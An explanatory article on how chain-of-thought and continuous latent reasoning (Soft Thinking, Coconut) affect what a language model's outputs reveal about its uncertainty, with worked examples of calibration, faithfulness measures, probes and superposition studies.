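# How reasoning in words changes what a language model conveys about its uncertainty

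## What is uncertainty in a reasoning model, and where can it be read?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each time the program extends the text, it computes a probability for every possible continuation and adds one of them. Most people who use the answer see only the resulting text. How far they should trust it depends partly on whether the text reflects the model's uncertainty, and on whether writing it removed or added uncertainty. Researchers have also built models that do part of their reasoning in vectors of numbers instead of words, which can be compared with models that reason only in words.

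A language model can be uncertain about how to phrase a claim or about whether the claim is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a language model's probabilities concern ways of phrasing a claim, while a person who calls a vaccine likely to work expresses confidence about the vaccine. A model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia may still split its probability between "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so that each phrasing gets a low probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about the claim itself. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, for instance when it is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training or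 a search tool could reduce it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, removed ambiguous questions from their tests because questions with a single right answer isolate the epistemic part, though they use the two labels the other way round.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly stay whole, but in a German example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, "Trägheit" (inertia) takes three tokens. The model stores one vector, the embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The embeddings of the text so far pass through many layers of a neural network, and each layer produces a new vector at each position. These vectors are hidden states. From the last one, h, the model computes a score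 (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, turns them into the next-token distribution:

p = softmax(W h)

where W is a matrix that the model learned in training.

Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a toy vocabulary of four possible next words. The softmax turns the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, which sharpens the distribution at values below 1 and flattens it at values above 1. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and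 to 0.95 at 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at 10. Uncertainty measured by sampling therefore depends on the temperature the operator chose, even though the logits stay the same.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures the spread of a distribution. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For the four words at temperature 1, it is 1.21 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely options. At temperature 0.1, it drops to about 0.2.

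Once the program has picked "all", it appends the embedding of "all" to the input and the cycle starts again. The 0.33 for "the" does not appear in the text. A reasoning model repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times to produce a reasoning trace, emits a marker that ends the thinking, and then writes its answer in the same way. This is discrete reasoning, usually called chain of thought.

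### Reasoning without picking a token

Continuous reasoning, or latent reasoning, feeds back a vector that need not be the embedding of any single token. Two methods dominate the discussion.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, leave the model untouched and change only what goes back in. The next input is a weighted average of token embeddings:

next input = Σₖ p[k] · e(k)

Here p[k] is the probability of token k and e(k) is its embedding. In the toy example, the input would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times that of "the", and so on. This weighted average is called a soft token. In practice, Zhang and colleagues first filter out improbable tokens and rescale the rest, so even a soft token omits part of the distribution. If the filter kept only "all" and "the", their weights would become 0.57 and 0.43. Thinking stops when the end marker becomes the most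 probable token, or earlier if entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. The model then writes its answer in ordinary sampled tokens.

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced, bypasses the vocabulary:

next input = h

Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. Special markers open and close this latent mode. Between them the method defines no next-token distribution, though a researcher can still compute softmax(W h) to inspect the hidden state. An ordinary model hasn't been trained to take its own hidden states as input, so Coconut has to train it to do so. Hao and colleagues start from written reasoning and, at stage k, replace its first k steps with continuous ones. They compute the loss only on the remaining text, so it doesn't require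 the vectors to encode the sentences they replaced.

Zhang and colleagues object that direct feedback scales badly. Models above roughly seven billion parameters usually use separate matrices for reading and writing tokens, so their hidden states and input embeddings occupy different spaces, which are hard to bridge even with extensive retraining. A soft token avoids this mismatch because it is built from input embeddings, but it can only lie among those embeddings, whereas a Coconut vector can lie anywhere. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of vector holds several candidate answers at once. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives a sceptical analysis.

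Both methods also remove random sampling. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *LEPO* that the same question therefore always yields the same continuous reasoning, and they restore variety by adding random noise to the log-probabilities before forming each soft token.

### Five places to look

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it answers "Canberra" after a short trace. An overseer, a person or program that must decide how far to trust the answer, could look for doubt in five places. The readings below are invented.

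| Signal | Reading for "Canberra" | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token confidence | "Can" at 0.80 times "berra" at 0.99, which gives 0.79 | Token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | 7 of 10 runs answer Canberra: 0.70 | Repeated runs, text only |
| Probe confidence | A small classifier outputs 0.65 | Hidden states, plus earlier answers already marked right or wrong |
| Stated confidence | The model writes "90%" when asked how sure it is | Text, plus the request for a figure |
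| Hedge | "I think it's Canberra" | Text |

Answer-token confidence is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed given the question, the trace and the earlier answer tokens. Longer answers get lower products simply because they have more tokens. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which raises the Canberra figure from 0.79 to 0.89. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that such choices, including which tokens count as the answer, change the measured confidence.

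*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measures sampling agreement by drawing ten answers and taking the share that matches the majority. Yona and colleagues draw twenty and take the share that does not contradict the answer being tested. The two methods can treat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" differently as birthplaces, because the strings differ but the answers are compatible. Agreement is popular because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need randomness. Near temperature zero, every run gives the same answer and agreement is 1, even if the underlying distribution is flat. Continuous reasoning without added noise has a similar problem, because runs can diverge only once the model starts to write its answer.

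A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple probe that averages the hidden states over the text, multiplies the average by a learned weight vector and adds a constant to estimate the chance that the answer is right. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text. The "internal confidence" that a probe measures is therefore partly a product of the probe itself.

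Stated confidence is a figure such as "61%" or a label such as "medium" that the model writes on request. A related method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Welch and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two, so 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no" gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They call this self-reported confidence, but it requires token probabilities and the reader never sees it in words.

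Hedges are the least exact of the five. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Reasoning traces have their own hedging vocabulary. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an analysis of four open models on mathematics problems, in which GPT-5 judged where the traces expressed doubt. "Wait" had a frequency of 73.0%, "maybe" 32.9% and "perhaps" 8.2%. An overseer who searched traces for the hedges of polite conversation would miss most of these expressions of doubt.

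The signals an overseer can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone can compute all five for a model whose weights are public. For a commercial model, hidden states are normally unavailable, and token probabilities may be too. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5 series have posted an error message saying that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", as in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, and another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them only after switching reasoning off. Without hidden states or token probabilities, an overseer can still use repeated runs, stated confidence and hedges, but the last two depend on how the model words its doubt.

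### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers: of the answers a model gives at 70%, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses a common layout of ten bins of equal width, with edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Ten invented answers, five of them right, fill three of those bins:

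| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.16. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this model is overconfident. Real evaluations need far more than ten answers, and the result also depends on the choice of bins.

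Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It can be measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which, as Sarfati and colleagues explain, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence. The five right and five wrong answers in the example form 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 7. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 19.5 / 25 = 0.78, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.

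Confidences can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Halving every confidence in the table preserves the ranking, so AUROC remains 0.78, but ECE grows to 0.23. If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 0.5, ECE falls to zero because half of them are right, and AUROC falls to 0.5 because the confidences no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this degenerate case as a reason to report both. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is less vulnerable to this problem. It worsens from 0.206 for the original confidences to 0.25 for the uniform ones.

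### Faithful expression

Neither calibration nor discrimination asks whether the words match the model's own state. Yona and colleagues propose a measure that does, and it ignores whether the answer is true. They define the decisiveness of a statement as the probability that a reader would assign to it judging only from the response, and they use a second language model as the stand-in reader. Internal confidence is sampling agreement. For a response with one assertion,

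faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If 70% of runs agree on Canberra, the bare sentence "The capital is Canberra" has a decisiveness near 1 and scores about 0.7. A hedged version that readers take as 70% likely scores 1. To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the score across ten levels of internal confidence, weighting each level equally, and *MetaFaith* (2025) later adopted this procedure. A model that never hedges gets 0.5. By simple arithmetic, a model that words every answer as a half-sure guess gets 0.75, even though its wording carries no information. A moderately good score therefore needs a second check of whether the model hedges more when its internal confidence is lower.

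A model can be faithful but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums. Suppose such a model answers ten questions, gives the same answer to each in all twenty runs, and states them all without hedging. Its internal confidence and decisiveness are both 1, so it is perfectly faithful, but if six of the answers are false, its ECE is 0.6. No change of wording would make it both faithful and calibrated, because it learned false information. Conversely, Lin and colleagues observe that a model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, in which case its stated confidence would match its accuracy without reflecting its own state.

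Words can fail to match internal confidence in three ways. Erasure is wording that shows less doubt than the model has, such as a plain "Canberra" when repeated runs split between Canberra and Sydney. Exaggeration is wording that shows more doubt than the model has, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps Canberra" when every run gives the same answer. Distortion is wording that varies with something other than confidence, such as hedging on every medical question and no geographical one. One answer can reveal erasure or exaggeration, but detecting distortion requires many answers. All three judgments depend on which internal measure is used as the reference. In the invented Canberra example, a stated 90% looks like mild erasure compared with an agreement of 0.70, but hardly any erasure compared with a length-corrected token confidence of 0.89.

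### Picking a token and describing doubt

Two steps affect what a reader learns about a model's internal uncertainty: picking tokens and describing the uncertainty in words. Discrete reasoning requires the model to pick a token at each position, and training can't change that. Describing uncertainty, however, is a skill the model can learn. After picking "Canberra" over "Sydney", it can write "but I am only 60% sure", so the reader learns about a split that the pick alone would have hidden. Lin and colleagues had to teach this skill to GPT-3, an early large model, with about ten thousand arithmetic examples that paired questions and answers with suitable confidence labels.

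Continuous reasoning changes how a model selects tokens as it reasons, but not how it describes its uncertainty. A Soft Thinking model can carry a weighted mixture of tokens through its whole trace and still answer "Canberra" without hedging, because it writes the answer in ordinary tokens and has not been trained to report the mixture.

A hedge is made of tokens, so it is sampled just as an answer is. If "perhaps" has a probability of 0.3 at the start of a sentence, about three runs in ten will include it, even though the model's internal state at that point is the same in all ten. A single trace is therefore a noisy sample of the model's hedging as well as of its answers.

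Most experiments vary only one of the two steps. Work on continuous reasoning replaces the step of picking a token, and it usually measures accuracy and rarely how the final answer expresses doubt. Work on hedges and stated confidence examines how models describe their uncertainty when they pick tokens as usual. A finding that continuous states preserve more of the distribution is therefore not evidence that a reader would learn more about the model's doubt. If models hedge badly, that doesn't show that picking tokens is the cause.

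## What is lost when the model settles on one word at each step?

When a language model picks a token, only that token goes into the text and the next input, but the model also keeps vectors from earlier positions. A common account of discrete reasoning leaves out these vectors and holds that the model discards its uncertainty with each pick. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ordinary generation as sampling a token, discarding the next-token distribution and passing on only the token. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *CoTS* that each pick discards the information in plausible alternatives.

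### How much one token can carry

Information theory offers a way to measure the loss. The pick is a channel: a distribution goes in and one token comes out. A choice among V options carries at most log₂ V bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, extend the bound to a whole trace:

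I(R; C | x) ≤ H(C | x) ≤ N log₂ V

Here x is the question, R is the reasoning behind a full solution, C is the written trace and N is its length in tokens. I is mutual information, the number of bits the trace reveals about the reasoning, and H is the entropy of the trace in bits. Grammar and meaning rule out most token sequences, so Chen and colleagues expect the real figure to be well below the bound.

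A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, a ratio of about 2,700. But the 40,960 bits are the vector's storage size, which is a poor measure of how much of the vector bears on the question. Chen and colleagues count only the bits that survive noise, and warn that hidden states can also carry spurious correlations.

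The 17-bit ceiling leaves room for a model to state its confidence in an answer, because a whole-number percentage takes fewer than seven bits and could fit in a token or two. But an ordinary pick is a single draw from the model's distribution, and it reveals little about the probabilities. Suppose a model puts 60% on A and 40% on B in one case, and 99% on A and 1% on B in another. Either can produce A, so a reader who thought the two splits equally likely and then sees A should raise the probability of the 99/1 split only to 62%. On average, a single draw supplies about 0.2 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two splits apart. Under greedy decoding, the output is A in both cases, so it supplies no information about which split produced it.

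A longer trace does not make up for this. A reader would need many draws from the same distribution to estimate a 60/40 split, but a trace contains only one draw from each distribution, because the next token comes from a new distribution that depends on A.

At most positions in a chat response, though, the model has little uncertainty to lose. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token predictions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as it wrote chat responses. The median was 0.02 (with natural logarithms), about the entropy of a 99.7/0.3 split between two tokens. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74.

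### What stays inside the model

To process a new token, a language model also consults earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. Each layer computes two vectors at every position, a key and a value, and the program stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. At a later position, the layer compares a new vector with the stored keys to decide how much weight each stored value gets. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes the process as an update of a memory:

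(cacheₜ, oₜ) = f(cacheₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After reading token xₜ, the model computes the next-token distribution from its last hidden state, oₜ. The next step takes in the newly picked token and the cache, but not oₜ, so the distribution itself is not carried forward. However, the cache contains keys and values that the layers computed on the way to oₜ. If those layers already represented both "Canberra" and "Sydney" as candidates, later positions can still attend to that information after the program has picked "Canberra".

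Several experiments show that models read stored results of this kind. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examines prompts that contain a record with a changeable field, such as the status of an order, followed by a decision that depends on it. While reading the prompt, the model works out the consequence of the field and stores it at later punctuation marks and line breaks. When it reaches the decision, it uses the stored conclusion instead of deriving it again from the field.

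G. and Lindsey found that later positions also use information about what the model was going to say. They gave Llama open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and in some runs they planted the first few words of the answer, such as "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether the opening had been planted. In five subject areas where it reliably detected the planting, it assigned "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored keys and values at the user's prompt with those from a prompt that asked about haggis directly, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap lowered the probability even when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model must have compared the written words with vectors stored before them.

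*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at positions before the word, Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident less often. Adding the same vector after the word had no such effect. Lindsey describes abilities of this kind as highly unreliable. The experiment also concerns a single intended word, so it doesn't establish that the model can look up a 60/40 split.

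Some information about the old distribution also survives in how the model processes the chosen token. G. and Lindsey found hidden states that track the token's surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. The surprise of A is 0.51 in the 60/40 case and 0.01 in the 99/1 case, so the same token can produce different hidden states. When they appended tokens of different probability to the same text, more surprising tokens led to higher entropy in the next distribution. Pushing the hidden states towards high surprise also raised entropy. But surprise is a single number that measures how improbable the chosen token was, so it doesn't identify the other candidates.

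Someone who has only the text has none of these stored vectors. Someone who also has the model's weights can rebuild them, because the keys and values follow deterministically from the hidden states, which follow from the text and the weights. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) confirms this by deleting the cache and recomputing it from scratch, which produced identical tokens. A reader who can run the model again on the text before A can therefore recover the 0.40 for B exactly. A reader with only the text lacks the function that turns it into probabilities.

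If the discarded distribution were a serious loss to the model itself, restoring it should help a good deal. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Mixture of Inputs, which feeds back a blend of the picked token and the distribution. The weight of token k in the blend is

w[k] = (H · p[k] + (β + 1 − H) · y[k]) / (β + 1)

where H is the entropy divided by its maximum, y[k] is 1 for the picked token and 0 for the others, and β is a setting. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four benchmarks. Feeding back the distribution without the extra weight on the picked token usually lowered accuracy, and for one model, QwQ-32B, the average fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. One reason may be that a pick also removes noise which a mixture would carry forward.

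The blend restores very little, however. With a 60/40 split, a vocabulary of 150,000 and β = 1, the unpicked token gets a weight of only 0.011. Yu and colleagues' method would give it 0.16, because it sets the share of the mixture by how close the two leading candidates are. On the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, their method averaged 81.5% accuracy over six benchmarks, against 76.3% for ordinary sampling. The mean share of the mixture in that run was 0.042, which fits the finding that most picks are not close. These gains suggest that the next input loses something useful, at least for accuracy.

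### Do hidden states encode the paths not taken?

Before looking for alternative paths inside a model, researchers need to know where the alternatives lead. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find out from text and token probabilities alone. They started from one trace by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. At each position they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and generated 30 continuations from each. They then averaged the final answers:

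oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at position t, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that begin with w. The result, oₜ, is the model's uncertainty about its final answer just before it picks the token at position t. Analysing one trace took about a million tokens, so the study covered only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

In one question about an actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", and nearly all the probability shifted to that wrong answer. Confidence rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last. In a physics question, the model had just written an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9. The next digit had a 54% probability of being "9" and a 29% probability of being "8". The model wrote "9.8" and was almost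 certain of the wrong option from then on. A reader of either trace would see a plain statement at the point where the model was most uncertain.

How often such forks occur depends on the task. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of traces on a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% on a multiple-choice exam, 27% on school mathematics and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. Some changes came at tokens that seemed unimportant, such as an opening bracket. They also found that small chances of diversion add up over a trace, even where no single alternative is likely.

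Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether hidden states contain this outcome distribution. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on ten algebra questions. At each position of a trace, they trained a linear probe to predict oₜ from the model's hidden state, and tested it on positions left out of the training. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the real one:

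| Source of the prediction | Error (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Hidden states of Gemma-2 2B, another model reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Zur and colleagues included a second model, Gemma, to separate information in the text from information found only in Llama. Gemma's processing of the text was enough for most of the improvement over the simple guesses. Llama's own states added less, and part of that gain could reflect the difference in size between the two models. Neighbouring positions also tend to have similar outcome distributions, which makes this an easier test than predicting uncertainty on unseen questions.

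The probes predict the outcome distribution at each position from the hidden state at that same position, so they don't show that the model still represents the alternatives fifty tokens later. Another of Zur and colleagues' experiments suggests that it may stop representing them. In a question about the profit on a book, they added a vector to Llama's hidden states to steer it towards the correct answer, a 3% profit. This often worked until the trace reached the word "loss" at token 114, and almost never worked after that. Across positions, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached that answer anyway. This part of the study used only four questions. Failed steering also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may still encode an option that this vector can't make it choose.

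In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent an unused alternative before they write anything. They trained small models to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, with no points in common. For puzzles that the model solved, they compressed its hidden states over the prompt into short codes and measured how much information these shared with the correct path that the model did not take. On short paths, the codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. The keys and values that the model computes from those states remain in the cache while it writes its answer, so information about the unused path is still available. The measure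 doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Traces that end in a wrong answer give more direct evidence of persistence. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues copied hidden states from a reasoning trace into another run of the model. The copied states could lead to the correct answer even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. The correct answer was therefore still recoverable from the model's internal states, although a reader of the trace would have seen only the wrong one.

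### Why confidence rises within a single trace

Picking tokens also changes how sure the model is by the end. Let r be a reasoning trace sampled from the model, let P(r) be its probability, and let P(a | r) be the probability of answer a once that trace is in place. Averaged over traces, the probability of an answer is

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(a | r)

Call the most probable answer on this average a*. In any one trace, the leading answer is at least as probable as a*, since it would not be leading otherwise. Averaging over traces preserves the inequality:

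max P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(a* | r) ≤ Σᵣ P(r) · max P(a | r)

The right-hand side is the model's average confidence in its leading answer after a trace. It can't be lower than the confidence in a*, and the two are equal only if a* leads, alone or tied, after every trace. This follows from convexity, because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

Suppose half of the traces leave A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and the other half leave A at 0.3 and B at 0.7. The probability of A still averages 0.6, so the traces haven't shifted the model towards A overall. But the model's confidence in the leading answer averages (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8, because the traces have divided a moderately uncertain state into two more confident ones that favor different answers.

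The same reasoning applies from one token to the next, because oₜ is an average over the tokens that could be picked at position t. Averaged over many sampled traces, confidence in the leading final answer therefore cannot fall as the text grows, though it can fall in a single trace, for instance when the model detects a mistake. By the end, this confidence is usually close to its maximum. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last few tokens of a response are nearly deterministic given the text before them, so once a trace contains "Mia Sara", the model will give that answer high answer-token confidence, no matter how widely its probability was spread across answers beforehand.

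The P(a) in this derivation is the probability of an answer across the model's own traces, which sampling agreement estimates. If the model answered immediately with no trace, its confidence would come from a different input, and the derivation places no limit on that confidence.

A rise in confidence does not in itself show that anything has gone wrong. A patient's test result also makes a doctor more confident on average, which is justified if the test is informative. When a model multiplies 17 by 24 in steps, its probability may start out spread over several numbers and end up almost entirely on 408. If answers reached this way at 0.98 confidence are right 98% of the time, the work in the trace fully justifies the rise. The inequality also holds for a trace that contains no useful work. Confidence becomes excessive only when it rises more than accuracy does, and how often that happens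 in real models has to be measured.

### An example in which the trace adds nothing

Imagine a large set of questions, each with two candidate answers. A is true for 60% of the questions and B for 40%. On every question, 60% of the model's traces lead to A and 40% to B, and which way a trace goes is independent of the truth. Each trace ends with a probability of 0.98 on the answer it has reached, and the program outputs that answer. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

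| | Trace reaches A | Trace reaches B |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 (right) | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (wrong) |
| B is true | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 (wrong) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 (right) |

The model is right in 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 of cases, but its confidence is always 0.98. It is therefore overconfident by 0.46, even though it gives each of the two answers exactly as often as that answer is correct. A reader can't detect this from any single trace, because every trace ends with the same high confidence.

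Repeated runs do reveal this uncertainty. Over many runs, 60% reach A, so an overseer who takes the majority answer and uses sampling agreement as the confidence will report A at 0.6. That answer is right 60% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy disappears, and accuracy improves by eight points. The estimate needs a fair number of runs, because its standard error is about 0.15 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred.

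Inspecting token probabilities along one trace might not reveal the 60/40 split. If the whole choice happens at one token, anyone with access to the probabilities can see that the token has a probability of 0.6. But suppose a trace starts out towards A and, at each of 51 positions, has a 1% chance of turning towards B for good. Each pick that keeps it on A would look 99% certain, even though the chance of staying with A through all 51 positions is 0.99^51, or about 0.6.

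Suppose instead that the reasoning helps, and 98% of the traces reach whichever answer is true. Each trace still ends with 0.98 confidence, but that now matches the accuracy. Someone who reads a single trace sees the same confidence in both cases, but could distinguish them by comparing repeated runs, since agreement is about 0.98 here and was about 0.6 before. Agreement is no longer a guide to accuracy when the traces share a mistake, as they would in the imagined model that had absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums.

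## Do continuous states keep several answers in play?

When a model picks a token, it leaves the other candidates out of its next input. A model that reasons in continuous states might keep them, a possibility researchers call superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say a model reasons in superposition at a given position if its hidden state there encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. Soft Thinking builds a mixture of candidates into the input, whereas Coconut would have to learn to form mixtures in its hidden states. Hao and colleagues argued that it did, and that its latent steps explored several branches of a logic puzzle at once. To be useful, though, a mixture has to persist through the network's layers and affect the answer.

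### How one vector can hold several paths

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) give the main theoretical argument in *Reasoning by Superposition*. In their puzzle, the prompt lists one-way links between points and names a starting point and two possible destinations. Only one destination can be reached from the start, and the model has to say which. They prove that a two-layer transformer, the network design behind current language models, can solve the puzzle in D continuous steps, where D is the largest number of links separating any two connected points.

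In this construction, the continuous state after c steps is a sum of embeddings:

state after c steps = (1/√m) · Σ e(v)

The sum includes the m points within c links of the start. Suppose the links are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d and d→e, and the question is whether r leads to e or f. The first step gives (r + a + b)/√3, the second gives (r + a + b + c + d)/√5, and the third adds e. The answer is e because f never enters the sum. The first layer of the network copies the source and target of each link to one position. In the second layer, the current state attends to the links whose source it already contains and adds their targets. A model that reasons in words has to choose between a and b at the start. If it chooses a, it reaches a dead end at c and must go back.

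For n points, the best known method that reasons in tokens with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps, while D is always less than n. Zhu and colleagues note that fewer written steps might suffice, so this comparison doesn't prove that words are slower. When they trained models on the puzzle, a two-layer model with continuous steps outperformed a twelve-layer model that reasoned in tokens. The two-layer model's states contained several branches, even though each training example showed only one best path.

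In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain how training on single paths can have this effect. They analyse a number μ, which measures how strongly the current state attends to links from points it already contains. If μ is too small, the model attends about equally to every link and cannot search, and if μ is too large, the model favours points with many incoming links. A point with two such links scores 2μ and a point with one scores μ, so a softmax would weight them in the ratio e^μ, which is 2.7 for μ = 1 and 148 for μ = 5. At 148, the model has almost committed to one branch on superficial evidence. They prove that in a simplified network under Coconut-style training, μ rises at first and then stays bounded, so several branches keep comparable weights. In earlier analyses of training without continuous steps, similar quantities grew without limit.

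Two features of the theory limit what it implies for large language models. First, the state in the construction is a list of the points reached so far, and the dead end at c has the same weight as d, which leads to the answer. The list holds several options, but its weights do not express how likely each one is to be right. Second, the proof assumes that all token embeddings are perpendicular to one another, so that adding one never disturbs the rest. This requires at least one dimension per token. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, has 151,643 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, so its token embeddings cannot all be perpendicular.

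### Soft tokens follow their most probable component

Researchers use the logit lens to follow a soft token through a network. It applies the output formula, softmax(W h), to hidden states from intermediate layers, which gives a provisional next-token distribution at each layer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used it on QwQ-32B as the model solved mathematics problems with Soft Thinking and with ordinary tokens. The entropy of these distributions followed almost identical profiles across layers in both cases, falling to nearly zero at the last layer. If soft tokens preserved alternatives, entropy should have stayed higher with Soft Thinking.

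The two runs produced different traces, so the researchers also replaced one soft token at a time with its most probable component and left everything before it unchanged. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. One reason is that the soft tokens were barely mixed: the entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms), about the same as a 96/4 split between two tokens. When the weights were more evenly spread, the candidates were often prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different ways to solve the problem.

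A soft token with nearly all its weight on one token cannot show how a model would handle an even mixture, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weights. In the middle layers, the hidden states still converged on those produced by the most probable token alone. Since that token had no extra weight in the mixture, the surrounding text or some property of the embeddings must have caused the convergence. With three equally weighted tokens at each step, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 97.1% with ordinary tokens.

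Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested mixtures at the positions where they should matter most. From nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning, they selected points where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, and mixed them with weights of 60% and 40%. They then compared the logit-lens readings for the mixture with those for each token alone. In the first two or three layers, the mixture showed signs of both continuations. In later layers, its overlap with the 60% token's continuation rose to 100%, while its overlap with the 40% token's continuation declined. The network had dropped most of the 40% option in a single pass, before the program picked any token.

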